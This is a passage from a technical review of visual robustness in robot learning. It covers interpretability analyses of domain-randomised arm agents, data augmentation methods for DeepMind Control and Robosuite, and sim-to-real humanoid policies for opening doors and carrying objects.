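*Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample. In a task where two simulated arms pass a hammer between them, the policy without memory had the saliency maps that were easiest for a human to interpret, with a clear focus on the handle of the box. Against new backgrounds, it succeeded in at most 5 per cent of episodes. Two policies that also used earlier observations had maps that were harder to interpret, but they succeeded in 20 and 58 per cent of episodes with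 the best data augmentation. They were also better in the unaltered scene, but this explains only part of the difference, because with the same augmentation they kept 35 and 65 per cent of their original success, against 11 per cent for the policy without memory.

Saliency therefore seems to have some predictive value when researchers measure it over many images and compare it with a specific change, but how sensible a single map looks to a person is a poor guide.

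### Filters and single units

The first layers of the arm networks consist of convolutional filters, small grids of weights that each respond to one visual pattern wherever it occurs in the image. Dai and colleagues compared the norms of these filters, the sums of the absolute values of their weights, in randomised and unrandomised agents. Randomisation shifted the norms upwards in the second layer but made little difference in the first.

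The other measure was spatial structure. It breaks each filter down into wave patterns, as one might break a sound down into frequencies, and calculates how evenly the filter's strength is spread over them. An untrained filter, which is random, has a nearly even spread, while a filter with a clear stripe or edge has most of its strength in a few waves. Randomisation made the filters more structured, mainly in the first layer. The reported p-values are tiny ($5.71\times10^{-27}$ for structure in the first layer), but they treat every filter as independent evidence. Filters from one network develop together, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the p-values.

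To see what the filters respond to, Dai and colleagues started from random images and adjusted the pixels step by step to excite one filter as strongly as possible. The resulting patterns were simpler and more colourful for unrandomised agents than for randomised ones. On both robots, the second-layer patterns of randomised agents looked like the red target with a blue-green surround. These patterns bear on whether the agents recognise the ball's shape. Such a filter would help to distinguish the ball from a large red floor, but a red cube would probably excite it too. That would fit the agents' low scores with the cube in nine positions.

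Visualisations of the filters also need checking. In the Jaco agent trained with randomisation and proprioception, the picture for one first-layer filter was almost black, which suggested that the filter did nothing, but switching it off reduced the agent's success rate from 81 to 72 per cent.

Dai and colleagues expected randomisation to make the networks more redundant, so that losing any one filter would matter less. They also used unit ablation, which switches off filters one at a time, to test this prediction on the best agent from each set-up, with the plain image and with added noise. The results did not support it. Losing a filter hardly affected the Fetch agents, whether or not they had trained with randomisation. The Jaco agents' scores varied more, and randomisation did not reduce the variation. Randomised agents only started from a higher score in the noisy scenes. In unfamiliar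 conditions, removing a filter sometimes improved performance.

The hypothesis may still be true in a form this test cannot detect, because removing filters one at a time does not show which pairs or larger groups can substitute for one another. The number of combinations grows too quickly to test them all.

### Freezing the memory

The clearest internal difference was in the LSTM layer, the agents' memory. Dai and colleagues held its state constant throughout the episode, so that the agent had to act on the current observation alone. They set the state to its average value in normal operation rather than to zero, because a network might use the state only as a fixed offset, and setting it to zero would then do harm unrelated to memory.

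| Set-up | Normal memory | Frozen memory | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, unrandomised, image only | 1.000 | 0.988 | 99% |
| Fetch, unrandomised, with proprioception | 1.000 | 0.990 | 99% |
| Fetch, randomised, image only | 0.983 | 0.658 | 67% |
| Fetch, randomised, with proprioception | 0.997 | 0.838 | 84% |
| Jaco, unrandomised, image only | 0.995 | 0.919 | 92% |
| Jaco, unrandomised, with proprioception | 0.995 | 0.943 | 95% |
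| Jaco, randomised, image only | 0.650 | 0.422 | 65% |
| Jaco, randomised, with proprioception | 0.991 | 0.746 | 75% |

The unrandomised agents did nearly as well without memory, while the randomised agents lost between 16 and 35 per cent of their success. All of these scores come from the plain scene, where colours stay the same and memory has no flicker to smooth out. The randomised agents had evidently learned to depend on memory and still did so where they may not have needed it. The test cannot show whether an agent trained without memory from the start would have done worse.

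Dai and colleagues also reset the trained weights of the recurrent layer to their random starting values, and for nearly all the agents this did little harm. This is compatible with the frozen-state result, because a recurrent layer with random weights still passes on traces of earlier images that the next layer can use, while a frozen state does not. The agents seem to have needed some record of the past, but most did not need training to improve how the recurrent layer kept it.

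A theoretical result offers one reason why randomisation should make memory valuable. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, model the simulator as a set of $M$ environments that differ in their physics, such as friction. One of them is the real world, but the agent does not know which. They ask how much reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy for the real environment:

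$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=V^{*}_{\text{real}}-V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

$V$ is the expected total reward over an episode of $H$ steps. Suppose there are two buttons, and only the left one gives a reward in one environment, while only the right one does in the other. A policy without memory can't learn which environment it is in, so it loses at least half the available reward in at least one of them, however long the episode lasts. A policy with memory can press one button, see whether it gives a reward, and choose correctly from then on.

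Chen and colleagues prove that the policy with the best average return over the whole set, if it may use its full history, has a gap of at most

$$O\left(D\sqrt{M^{3}H\log(MH)}\right)$$

where $D$ limits how long it takes to get from any state to any other. Leaving the logarithm aside, an episode a hundred times longer multiplies this bound by only ten, so the average loss per step shrinks. Without memory, the worst-case loss can grow in proportion to $H$. If the environments differ clearly enough for the agent to tell them apart, the bound is tighter still and grows only with powers of $\log H$.

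Experiments with randomised physics suggest the same. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) reports that policies with memory coped with more variation in training and worked better on a real robot. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), which used a robot hand to turn an object, the policy with an LSTM had a higher median number of consecutive successful rotations than policies without one. The results were noisy, with the LSTM policy's ten attempts ranging from 1 rotation to 50. However, the LSTM's state could also be used to predict the simulator's random settings, as one would expect if the policy were identifying its environment.

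The arm agents fit this theory only loosely. Their physics never changed, and the simulator drew new colours at every time step, so there was no fixed environment to identify. More likely, single images had become less reliable. The ball stays still for the whole episode, so an agent that combines several views of it can still locate it when the table behind it happens to be red in one of them. An agent with memory can also estimate its arm's position from the previous one. This would explain why the randomised image-only agents lost more than those with joint readings, 33 against 16 per cent on the Fetch and 35 against 25 on the Jaco.

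Dai and colleagues also trained agents whose scenes changed only once per episode, but published no frozen-memory test of them. If those agents depended on memory just as much, smoothing over flicker could not be the whole explanation.

### Overlap between altered scenes

The last method compares the networks' internal activity across the test conditions. If an agent ignores a yellow ball, its activations should be much the same with and without the ball. Dai and colleagues measured this with a score from *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (Frosst, Papernot and Hinton, 2019).

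The entanglement score is close to zero when the activations from each test condition form their own cluster, and it rises as the conditions mix. Each recorded set of activations is a point labelled with its test condition. The score depends on the probability that a point has the same label as another point picked at random, with nearby points much more likely to be picked than distant ones. It is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all points.

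In the LSTM layer, the last before the output, the Jaco agents with proprioception scored 0.66 without randomisation and 1.37 with it. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 52 and 25 per cent that a neighbour comes from the same condition. Seven equally common conditions would score about 1.95 if completely mixed. For the Fetch agents with proprioception, the scores were 0.45 without randomisation and 1.15 with it. The increase was smaller among image-only agents, from 0.68 to 0.92 on the Fetch and from 0.68 to 0.73 on the Jaco. Randomised agents scored higher in every layer.

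Dai and colleagues take this as support for the idea that randomisation makes agents largely insensitive to irrelevant visual changes, rather than giving them a separate strategy for each. The reasoning holds when two scenes produce the same activations in a layer, because the later layers then receive the same input and the agent must act the same way in both.

The scores are less reliable. Dai and colleagues calculated them after compressing the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances. They also report that the score's temperature, which determines how much distant points count, was zero. It cannot have been exactly zero, because the formula divides by it.

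Failure can also lower the score. An agent that goes to the wrong object then sees different images and moves its arm differently, so its activations diverge from those of a successful episode. If the recordings come from the agents' own attempts, as they appear to, failures may have caused some of the separation among unrandomised agents, rather than the other way round.

Overlap between activations from different conditions is not always desirable. A network that ignored the image would produce complete overlap but rarely reach the ball. Something similar may have happened when the camera moved. In plots of the Jaco agents with proprioception, activations from the moved camera typically overlapped with those from the normal scene, while noise and dim light produced the most separate clusters. Yet the randomised agents of this type did far better in noise, despite their changed activations,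 than with the camera moved. Activations should change after a camera move, because the agent has to interpret the ball's position in the image differently.

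## Control agents trained on clean images and tested on altered ones

Dai and colleagues varied the simulator but did not alter its images. Other researchers instead train the agent in a single scene whose colours, lights and camera never change, so any variety in the images comes from data augmentation. They then test the agent zero-shot in altered versions of the scene.

Most of this work uses the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies with simple tasks. A two-legged walker has to stand or walk, a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it, and a cup has to catch a ball on a string. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The score is the return, or total reward, so it ranges from 0 to 1,000 and is not a success rate. A walker that scores 500 may have walked slowly throughout, or walked well for half the episode and then fallen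 over.

### Test sets from 2020 to 2024

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which has four test sets. Colour easy and colour hard randomise the colours of the background, the floor and the agent's own body. In video easy, a natural video replaces the sky, and in video hard it replaces everything except the agent. A walker trained only on randomly cropped images scored 606 on video easy and 56 on video hard. Hansen and Wang found that such agents tended to rely on cues like shadows, which may be missing in the test.

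None of the four sets moves the camera. In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) added camera changes to changes of background and colour, and graded the tests by intensity. They considered the original suite a poor proxy for learning on real robots. The camera, background and colours all keep changing during the episode, which makes the test demanding, but a low score does not show which of the three changes caused it.

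In *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024) also separated the kinds of change. Their benchmark, DMC-GB2, has six sets of appearance changes (colours, videos and both together, each at two levels) and six of geometric changes (rotations, shifts and both together). They argue that earlier benchmarks mostly tested appearance, so nobody had noticed how badly the leading methods coped with geometric changes.

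### Edited images in place of varied scenes

The simplest edit is random shift, which moves the whole picture a few pixels. It helps agents learn from less experience but adds little robustness, so researchers call it a weak augmentation. Strong augmentations change the picture much more. Random overlay, which Hansen and Wang introduced, blends the image $o$ with an unrelated photograph $\varepsilon$:

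$$o'=(1-\alpha)\,o+\alpha\,\varepsilon$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the photograph and the scene equal weight, and drew the photographs from a collection of 1.8 million images of places. Random convolution passes the image through a filter with random weights, which changes colours and textures but leaves shapes in place.

Both edits look little like the test scenes, but they serve as a substitute for scene randomisation because they show the agent many different pictures in which the right action is the same. They also affect every pixel, including those of the agent's body, whereas Dai and colleagues kept the ball red throughout. Developers of humanoid robots now randomise the scene itself on a large scale.

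### Why strong augmentation upsets value learning

Most of these agents do not use PPO. They learn a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after action $a$ in situation $s$. One network, the critic, makes the estimate, and another, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The two usually share an encoder, the convolutional layers that turn an image into a list of numbers. The critic learns by moving its estimate towards a target:

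$$y=r+\gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next image, $a'$ is the action the actor chooses for that image, and $\bar{Q}$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. Because the target includes an estimate from $\bar{Q}$, errors in the critic can feed back into its training.

*Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) traces the instability to two problems. The first is a randomly varying target. Suppose the critic values the next image at 60 with a forest laid over it and at 75 with a kitchen laid over it. The target then changes with the photograph, even though the walker's position is the same in both images. Image classifiers avoid this problem because their labels stay fixed when the images are altered.

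The other problem is that learning the task is hard even from clean images. While the network still fits the edited images badly, its large errors on them dominate the updates and make its estimates for clean images less accurate too.

Training agents directly on edited images can help or hurt, depending on the edit. When Hansen and Wang did this, the agents' scores on video easy averaged 277 over five tasks with random convolution and 743 with random overlay. Agents trained with random cropping alone, without either of these stronger augmentations, averaged 521.

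### SODA and SVEA

*A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes between methods that stabilise training on augmented images and methods that keep those images out of reinforcement learning.

 

Hansen and Wang's own method, SODA (soft data augmentation), is one that the 2022 survey counts as decoupled. After every two ordinary learning updates on clean images, the agent takes a fresh batch of recorded images and edits each of them. The shared encoder and two small extra networks turn the edited image into a vector $\hat{z}$ of 100 numbers, while slowly updated copies turn the clean original into a vector $z^{*}$. The agent then adjusts the encoder to reduce the distance between the two, after scaling both to length 1:

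$$L_{\text{SODA}}=\left\lVert \frac{\hat{z}}{\lVert\hat{z}\rVert}-\frac{z^{*}}{\lVert z^{*}\rVert}\right\rVert^{2}$$

An encoder that mapped every image to the same vector would make this loss zero, but the actor would then get no information about the image, so the ordinary updates push the encoder away from this solution.

SVEA (stabilised Q-value estimation under augmentation), the method of Hansen, Su and Wang, does let edited images into the critic's training, but only in one place. It computes the target $y$ from the clean next image, so the target no longer depends on the edit. The critic then estimates the value of the current image twice, once clean and once edited, and training pulls both estimates towards the same target:

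$$L_{\text{SVEA}}=\tfrac12\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(Q(s^{\text{aug}},a)-y\big)^2$$

Half of the loss is computed on clean images, which keeps the edited images from dominating training. The actor trains only on clean images and becomes robust indirectly, through the encoder it shares with the critic.

Averaging the published scores over the five tasks gives these results:

| Method | Colour hard | Video easy |
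|---|---|---|
| Random shift only | 603 | 578 |
| SODA with convolution | 850 | 583 |
| SODA with overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA with convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA with overlay | 889 | 848 |

Against video backgrounds, the choice of edit mattered more than the method. Switching from convolution to overlay added 227 points for SODA and 161 for SVEA, while switching from SODA to SVEA added 104 with convolution and 38 with overlay. Hansen and Wang suggest that convolution captures fewer kinds of variation and misses local changes of colour, for example.

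In one comparison of augmentation with scene randomisation, a simulated arm pushes a cube to a target. The test scenes vary the camera, lighting and textures as well as the colours or the background. An agent trained with randomly coloured scenes scored 9.3 in training, 7.8 with new colours and 7.0 with video backgrounds. SODA with overlay scored 21.3, 18.0 and 13.9, and an agent without strong augmentation scored 14.5, 7.2 and 0.9. The scene-randomised agent lost the fewest points when the scenes changed, but it had learned the task less well than the others. That may be due more to the difficulty of training than to randomisation itself, since SODA protects the learning process and this agent had no such protection.

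Hansen and colleagues tested SVEA on a simulated Kinova arm in 25 scenes with different cameras, colours, lighting and backgrounds. In a reaching task, an agent trained with random shift alone succeeded in every training episode but only 60 per cent of test episodes. SVEA with convolution succeeded in every training episode and 89 per cent of test episodes. An agent that learned directly from convolved images did better in the test scenes (77 per cent) than in the plain training scene (59 per cent). They think this is because it had learned only from edited images. The randomised Jaco agents similarly missed a third of the balls in the plain scene. Pushing a cube was harder, and SVEA's success rate fell from 72 per cent in training to 48 per cent in the test scenes.

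### Images that rotate and shift

SVEA's indirect approach to robustness depends on the encoder producing the same output for clean and edited images. Almuzairee and colleagues point out that a convolutional encoder can learn to do this for changes in colour but not for changes in geometry. When the walker moves to the left of the image, the filters' response also moves left in the encoder's output. The actor, trained only on clean images, then receives an input unlike any it received in training.

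Their own method, SADA (stabilised actor-critic under data augmentation), therefore trains the actor on edited images as well. The actor chooses an action from the edited image, but the critic judges the action from the clean one. The critic's training stays much as in SVEA. Averaged over six tasks, with the same strong augmentations available to every method except the first, the results on DMC-GB2 were:

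| Method | Geometric changes | Appearance changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random shift only | 184 | 322 |
| Strong augmentation of all inputs | 217 | 246 |
| SVEA | 232 | 527 |
| SADA without augmentation of the critic | 655 | 432 |
| SADA | 690 | 658 |

The two middle rows fit the explanation well. Only the critic's loss updates the encoder, so augmenting the critic's images helps with changes to colours and backgrounds, which the encoder can learn to ignore. The encoder cannot remove rotations and shifts, so the actor must learn to interpret them, and augmenting the actor's images helps it do so.

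The high geometric score needs some caution because SADA trained with random rotations and shifts, the same kinds of change used in the geometric tests. The appearance tests differ more from the edits used in training. Rotating or shifting an image is also only a rough substitute for moving a real camera.

### Planning inside a learned model

*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) assembled a broader benchmark and found no existing method that could handle all its tasks and kinds of change. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) follows RL-ViGen's test procedure and studies model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses the predictions to choose or practise them.

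VIGOR builds on the TD-MPC2 algorithm. Its encoder $h$ turns an image $x_t$ into a vector $z_t$, and a dynamics model $d$ predicts the next vector from the current one and an action. At each time step, the agent generates 512 candidate sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead over three steps, refines the best candidates, and carries out the first action of the sequence it selects. An unfamiliar background can distort the starting vector, which makes the dynamics model's first prediction worse. Later predictions also get worse, because each takes the previous prediction as input.

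Park and colleagues change the training in three ways. They first split each batch of recorded images in half. One half gets only a random shift, and the other gets a random shift followed by an overlay. The encoder turns this mixed batch into starting vectors $\hat{z}_t$, and the dynamics model rolls them forward using the recorded actions:

$$\hat{z}_{t+k}=d(\hat{z}_{t+k-1},a_{t+k-1})$$

The dynamics-level consistency loss compares each prediction with the encoding of the image that actually followed, after only a weak edit $\tau^{w}$:

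$$L_{\text{DC}}=\left\lVert \hat{z}_{t+k}-\mathrm{sg}\big(h(\tau^{w}(x_{t+k}))\big)\right\rVert^{2}$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$, for stop-gradient, means that the update treats the target as fixed, so training moves the prediction towards the weakly edited encoding. A starting image with a forest laid over it has to lead to the same predicted future as a clean one.

The remaining change is an encoder-level loss, adapted from SODA. It compares encodings of the same frame after a weak edit ($z^{w}$) and after a weak and a strong edit ($z^{ws}$):

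$$L_{\text{ES}}=\left\lVert \frac{z^{ws}_t}{\lVert z^{ws}_t\rVert}-\frac{\mathrm{sg}(z^{w}_t)}{\lVert \mathrm{sg}(z^{w}_t)\rVert}\right\rVert^{2}$$

This loss is meant to stop the other loss from making the encoder drift. Researchers working with large pretrained robot models have applied a similar idea to actions instead of encodings.

The closest earlier method, Dr. G, also makes weakly and strongly edited versions of each image. It applies contrastive losses to both encodings and predictions, which pull two versions of the same image together and push different images apart. It also trains the agent to work out which action led from one state to the next.

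Park and colleagues ran nine methods with ten random seeds each, on six DeepMind Control tasks and on four tasks in Robosuite, a simulator for robot arms. The mean scores of the most relevant methods, over all test changes, were:

| Method | DeepMind Control | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, unmodified | 599.1 | 40.2 |
| Dr. G | 623.7 | 54.0 |
| DrQ-v2 (random shift, no model) | 626.1 | 41.0 |
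| DreamerV3 (model-based, no planning when acting) | 635.3 | 64.3 |
| SVEA | 726.2 | 82.8 |
| SRM (masks bands of spatial frequencies) | 752.0 | 91.8 |
| VIGOR | 777.6 | 131.8 |

VIGOR clearly improves on the algorithm it modifies and learns almost as fast. On the DeepMind Control tasks, it beats the next best method by only 3.4 per cent and SVEA, which is five years older, by 7 per cent.

Applying strong augmentation to the whole batch also destabilises model-based agents. On two DeepMind Control tasks, the variant trained this way averaged 399, or 48 per cent of VIGOR's 823, while the variant trained with only weak augmentation reached 83 per cent. The order reversed on two Robosuite tasks, where strong augmentation alone reached 62 per cent and weak augmentation alone 47 per cent. VIGOR's half-and-half split of weak and strong augmentation did best on both pairs of tasks.

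Park and colleagues conclude that strategies designed for agents without a learned model fail when transferred naively. That is true of this variant, but their comparison did not include SADA, which Almuzairee and colleagues had already applied to TD-MPC2, reporting better stability and generalisation.

The evidence that errors compound over the planning steps is reasonable but indirect. Removing the dynamics-level loss cut the Robosuite score to 46 per cent of VIGOR's, while removing the encoder-level loss cut it only to 88 per cent, as one would expect if the predictions were the weak point. However, unmodified TD-MPC2 did only slightly worse than DrQ-v2, which has no model in which errors could compound. A more direct test would measure whether altered scenes reduce performance more when the planning horizon is longer. Park and colleagues trained VIGOR with horizons of three, five and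 ten steps, but reported only how well it learned in the clean scene.

### Which changes remain hardest

For the DeepMind Control tasks, the procedure tests seven kinds of change separately, each at an easy and a hard level: the agent's colour, the background's colour, a video background, the camera's position, and the lamp's position, colour and movement. None of these changes adds an object to the foreground or hides part of the agent, so the tests provide little evidence about how agents cope with distractors and occlusion.

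Changing the agent's own colour seems to be one of the milder tests, since Park and colleagues describe no sharp drop from it. Background changes are harder, and unmodified TD-MPC2's normalised score fell to about 0.32 with hard background colours and 0.05 with hard video backgrounds. Video backgrounds were the only kind of change on which VIGOR did not score best or close to best. SimGRL, a method without a learned model that trains on shifted overlays, had the best score on hard videos, at about 0.79.

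The effect of lighting depends largely on what changes. A hard change in the light's colour, which tints the agent as well as its surroundings, brought TD-MPC2 down to about 0.32, as low as changing the background colours did. DreamerV3 also dropped sharply. Park and colleagues do not single out a moved or moving lamp as a cause of such drops.

Small camera shifts seriously impaired DreamerV3 at the hard level, but VIGOR handled them well, possibly because it was trained with random shifts of up to four pixels. In an additional test, Park and colleagues rotated the camera by up to 27 degrees at the easy level and 72 degrees at the hard level, changed its distance, and in one version let it drift during the episode. Performance fell sharply, and no method kept reliable control. Some of these failures were unavoidable because the cart and pole sometimes left the picture entirely.

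VIGOR trained with random convolution did well on colour changes but dropped sharply on video backgrounds, the same pattern SODA and SVEA had shown years earlier. This qualifies Park and colleagues' description of VIGOR's robustness as "augmentation-agnostic", which they based on its strong average results when they replaced overlay with other edits. The consistency losses help with whatever variation the edits supply, so the choice of edit still determines which changes the agent can handle.

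### The low scores on Robosuite

VIGOR's lead on Robosuite is 43.6 per cent, but over a low score. Episodes there last up to 500 steps, and Robosuite's standard reward is at most 1 per step, so an average of 131.8 is about a quarter of the maximum. The average also combines very different tasks:

| Task | TD-MPC2 | SRM | VIGOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 1.0 | 92.5 | 143.9 |
| Lifting a cube | 1.8 | 25.5 | 35.4 |
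| Placing a nut on a peg | 0.7 | 10.2 | 15.5 |
| Inserting a peg in a hole | 157.4 | 239.1 | 332.6 |

Nearly all of TD-MPC2's score comes from the peg task, probably as partial credit. SimGRL averaged 137 on this task with a standard deviation of only 13, which looks more like a fixed reward for getting near the hole than a mixture of successes and failures. About nine tenths of VIGOR's lead over SRM comes from the door and the peg. On the door, VIGOR's standard deviation of 202 exceeds its mean of 144, so it must have earned a large reward in some episodes and very little in many others. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, is 58.7 for VIGOR and 50.5 for SRM, and their confidence intervals overlap.

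These scores imply that agents of this kind still cannot reliably handle objects in a heavily altered scene, even when they do well on the walker and the cart. Part of the reason may be that manipulation requires more precision. A walker can keep walking after slightly misjudging its position, but a gripper that misjudges a cube's position misses it, as James and colleagues' arm did under the spotlight. The Robosuite tests also change several properties of the scene at once. VIGOR's average score across the door and peg tasks fell from 332 at the easy level to 237 at the hard level and 146 at the extreme level.

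A low average can also mean the agent never learned the task well in the clean scene. The DreamerV3 version of Park and colleagues' method averaged 98.1 on Robosuite. It scored considerably lower than the TD-MPC2 version in the unaltered scenes, but its score barely fell between the easy and extreme levels, where it had the highest interquartile mean of all the methods.

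## Humanoid robots trained with large-scale visual randomisation

Developers of humanoid robots mostly vary the simulated scene rather than the images. Their simulators render thousands of realistic scenes at once, each with its own materials and lighting. Xue, He and colleagues used such a simulator to train DoorMan, a policy that opens real doors after training only in simulation (*Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, 2025).

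The robot, a Unitree G1, receives colour images from one camera on its body. It has to find the handle, turn it against a spring, push or pull the door open, and walk through without falling. The policy directs a ready-made controller that keeps the robot balanced and walking. The camera moves with every step, and the robot's hand can block the camera's view of the handle just when the policy needs it.

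### Three stages of training

Learning this task directly from images by trial and error would be very slow, because a robot that moves at random almost never opens a door and rendering images slows the simulator. Xue and colleagues therefore used teacher-student training. The teacher is a policy that receives information available only in the simulator, such as the exact position of the handle relative to each hand. It learned with PPO, with separate rewards for six stages of the task, from walking up to the door to passing through it.

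The teacher was penalised for collisions and strain during clumsy early grasps, so it learned to avoid the handle. To solve this, the training system saved a snapshot of the simulation whenever an attempt reached a new step, and started some later attempts from these snapshots. With a store of 100 snapshots, the teacher reached every step within about 1,700 training iterations, but without any it did not learn to grasp the handle.

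In the second stage, a student with an LSTM for memory learned to imitate the teacher using only camera images and joint readings. It was trained with DAgger, a method in which the student controls the robot and learns to match the action the teacher would have taken in each situation. A student that only copied the teacher's own attempts would never learn to recover from its own mistakes. *Visual Sim-to-Real Learning for Robotic Insertion under Geometric Variations* (2026), a study of a robot that installs steel reinforcing bars, reports that replacing DAgger with plain copying lowered the success rate from 96.1 to 68.9 per cent.

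DoorMan's students stopped improving at success rates of 50 to 70 per cent, although the teachers reached 80 to 90. Xue and colleagues attribute the gap to the student's limited view. When the hand covers the handle, the teacher still has the handle's exact position, while the student has to match the teacher's movement from an image that doesn't show the handle. Imitation also doesn't train the student to keep the handle in sight, because the teacher doesn't need to see it.

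Other robots show the same gap. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained a teacher that inserted a peg in 95 per cent of simulated attempts, but its camera-based student succeeded in only 55 per cent. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes a remedy for the same task. The new teacher received points on the objects' surfaces instead of exact positions, which reduced its information advantage over the student, and the student's success rate rose to 98–99 per cent. The new version also treated symmetrical orientations of the peg as equivalent, which may have made the task easier.

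In DoorMan's third stage, the student learned from its own successes and failures through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. The student makes a group of attempts, and attempt $i$, with return $R_i$, receives the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and eight out of ten attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success has an advantage of 0.5 and each failure an advantage of −2. All the actions in an attempt share its advantage, and the update uses PPO's clipped objective. DoorMan's actual reward was mainly this success signal, with small penalties for jerky movement.

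GRPO raised the students' success to between 80.8 and 85.8 per cent, about the teachers' level. Xue and colleagues also saw the robot keep the handle in view and adjust its hand position to avoid hiding it, which the teacher had never demonstrated. The policy had learned to prevent occlusion rather than cope with it. The 2019 arms had fixed cameras, so their policies could at most have moved the arm out of the way.

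The paper describes this behaviour but does not measure how often the handle was visible before and after the third stage. Some of the improvement probably had other causes, since trial and error also corrects ordinary imitation errors. In *SUGARv2* (2026), which trained a humanoid to pick up and carry objects, imitating a teacher was less successful on all five tasks than combining imitation with reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning from scratch almost never succeeded with the same training budget. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) instead trains the camera-based policy by reinforcement learning alone, on the grounds that a strong teacher does not guarantee an equally capable student.

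### Grey, coloured and textured doors

During training, the simulator chose the material of every surface from a large library, and about once a second it gave a surface a new material. It took the lighting from more than 5,000 panoramic images of indoor and outdoor places at different times of day. Each panorama surrounds the scene, so changing it changes the surroundings as well as the brightness. The simulator varied the camera's position and lens only slightly.

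To measure what each part contributed, Xue and colleagues trained six versions and tested them in simulation on doors with textures they had held back from training. Each success rate comes from 120 attempts. The lever doors have a handle that turns, and the robot either pushes or pulls them open:

| Surfaces in training | Varied lighting | Push lever | Pull lever | Push bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
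| Plain grey | No | 10.8% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Solid colours | Yes | 67.5% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| 10% of textures | No | 58.3% | 50.8% | 76.7% |
| 10% of textures | Yes | 79.2% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| All textures | No | 73.3% | 55.8% | 76.7% |
| All textures | Yes | 85.8% | 80.8% | 85.0% |

The effect of textures is clearest in the three rows without varied lighting. Average success rose from 12 per cent with grey surfaces to 62 per cent with a tenth of the textures, but only 7 points further with the full library. With varied lighting, success was 6 points higher with the full library than with a tenth of it. A gap of that size on a single door type could easily be chance, because a success rate near 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points with 120 attempts.

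Varying the lighting added 12.5, 25.0 and 8.3 points on the three doors when the policy had trained with all textures, and 20.9, 26.7 and 0.8 points when it had trained with a tenth of them. In both cases, the largest gain was on pulling a lever door open, the longest and hardest of the tasks.

The table does not isolate the effect of lighting, because no version combined grey doors with varied lighting, or solid colours with fixed lighting. Still, textures and lighting seem partly interchangeable, since solid colours with varied lighting averaged 68 per cent and all textures with fixed lighting averaged 69 per cent.

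Replacing solid colours, which resemble the randomisation used in 2017, with the full set of textures raised the average score from 68 to 84 per cent. Xue and colleagues credit this gain to modern high-fidelity rendering, but the comparison changed the materials, not the renderer. The test doors also had textures from the same kind of library as the training textures. A policy trained on solid colours had never seen wood grain before the test, so its lower score may reflect a lack of variety more than a lack of realism.

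### Results on real doors

On real doors, DoorMan succeeded in 83 per cent of attempts. Expert human operators who controlled the same robot through a virtual reality headset succeeded in 80 per cent, and operators with less than a day's experience succeeded in 60 per cent. The policy was also faster than both groups. None of the real doors or their surroundings had appeared in training.

The real-world tests show that the whole system works outside simulation, but they do not isolate the contribution of visual randomisation. Xue and colleagues do not report real-world results for the versions trained on grey doors or with fixed lighting, and the real doors differed from one another in several ways at once. The comparison with humans is weak evidence about vision, because the operators struggled mainly to judge the force of the springs and follow the swing of the door, neither of which they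 could feel through the headset.

Scores in simulation also do not reliably predict scores on the real robot. The peg-inserting student of Yin and colleagues scored 55 per cent in simulation and 85 per cent on the real robot. Another of their students, trained to put a drawer into a cabinet, fell from 84 per cent in simulation to 15 per cent in reality. Yin and colleagues attribute the fall to small errors in how the simulator models the robot's motors, which more visual variety would not correct.

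### Carrying objects between two tables

A month before DoorMan, largely the same team published *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025), which trained the same robot to walk between two tables, put down an object, pick up another and turn around. Like DoorMan, VIRAL has a PPO teacher and a camera-based student, but it has no final stage of reinforcement learning. The student trained in about 65,000 simulated scenes at once on 64 graphics cards.

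VIRAL's randomisation includes the camera, which the simulator shifted by up to 2 to 5 cm and tilted by up to about 3 to 6 degrees, depending on the axis. Xue and colleagues trained separate versions, each without variation in one of materials, lighting or camera position, and tested them in simulated scenes in which everything varied. Each omission lowered success. A version trained with no randomisation succeeded 64.9 per cent as often as the full one.

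DoorMan lost far more, with its grey-door version keeping only 14 per cent of the full version's average success. The papers do not explain the difference, but VIRAL's student starts from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network that may already cope with unfamiliar colours and lighting. The plain grey doors were also unusually different from the textured test doors.

VIRAL's student policies did better when they received past observations as well as the current one, and longer histories helped more. This adds to the frozen-memory finding of 2019, because the policies without a history were trained without one from the start. However, randomisation may not be why the history helped, since the student has no direct reading of its walking speed or finger positions and can estimate these from earlier observations.

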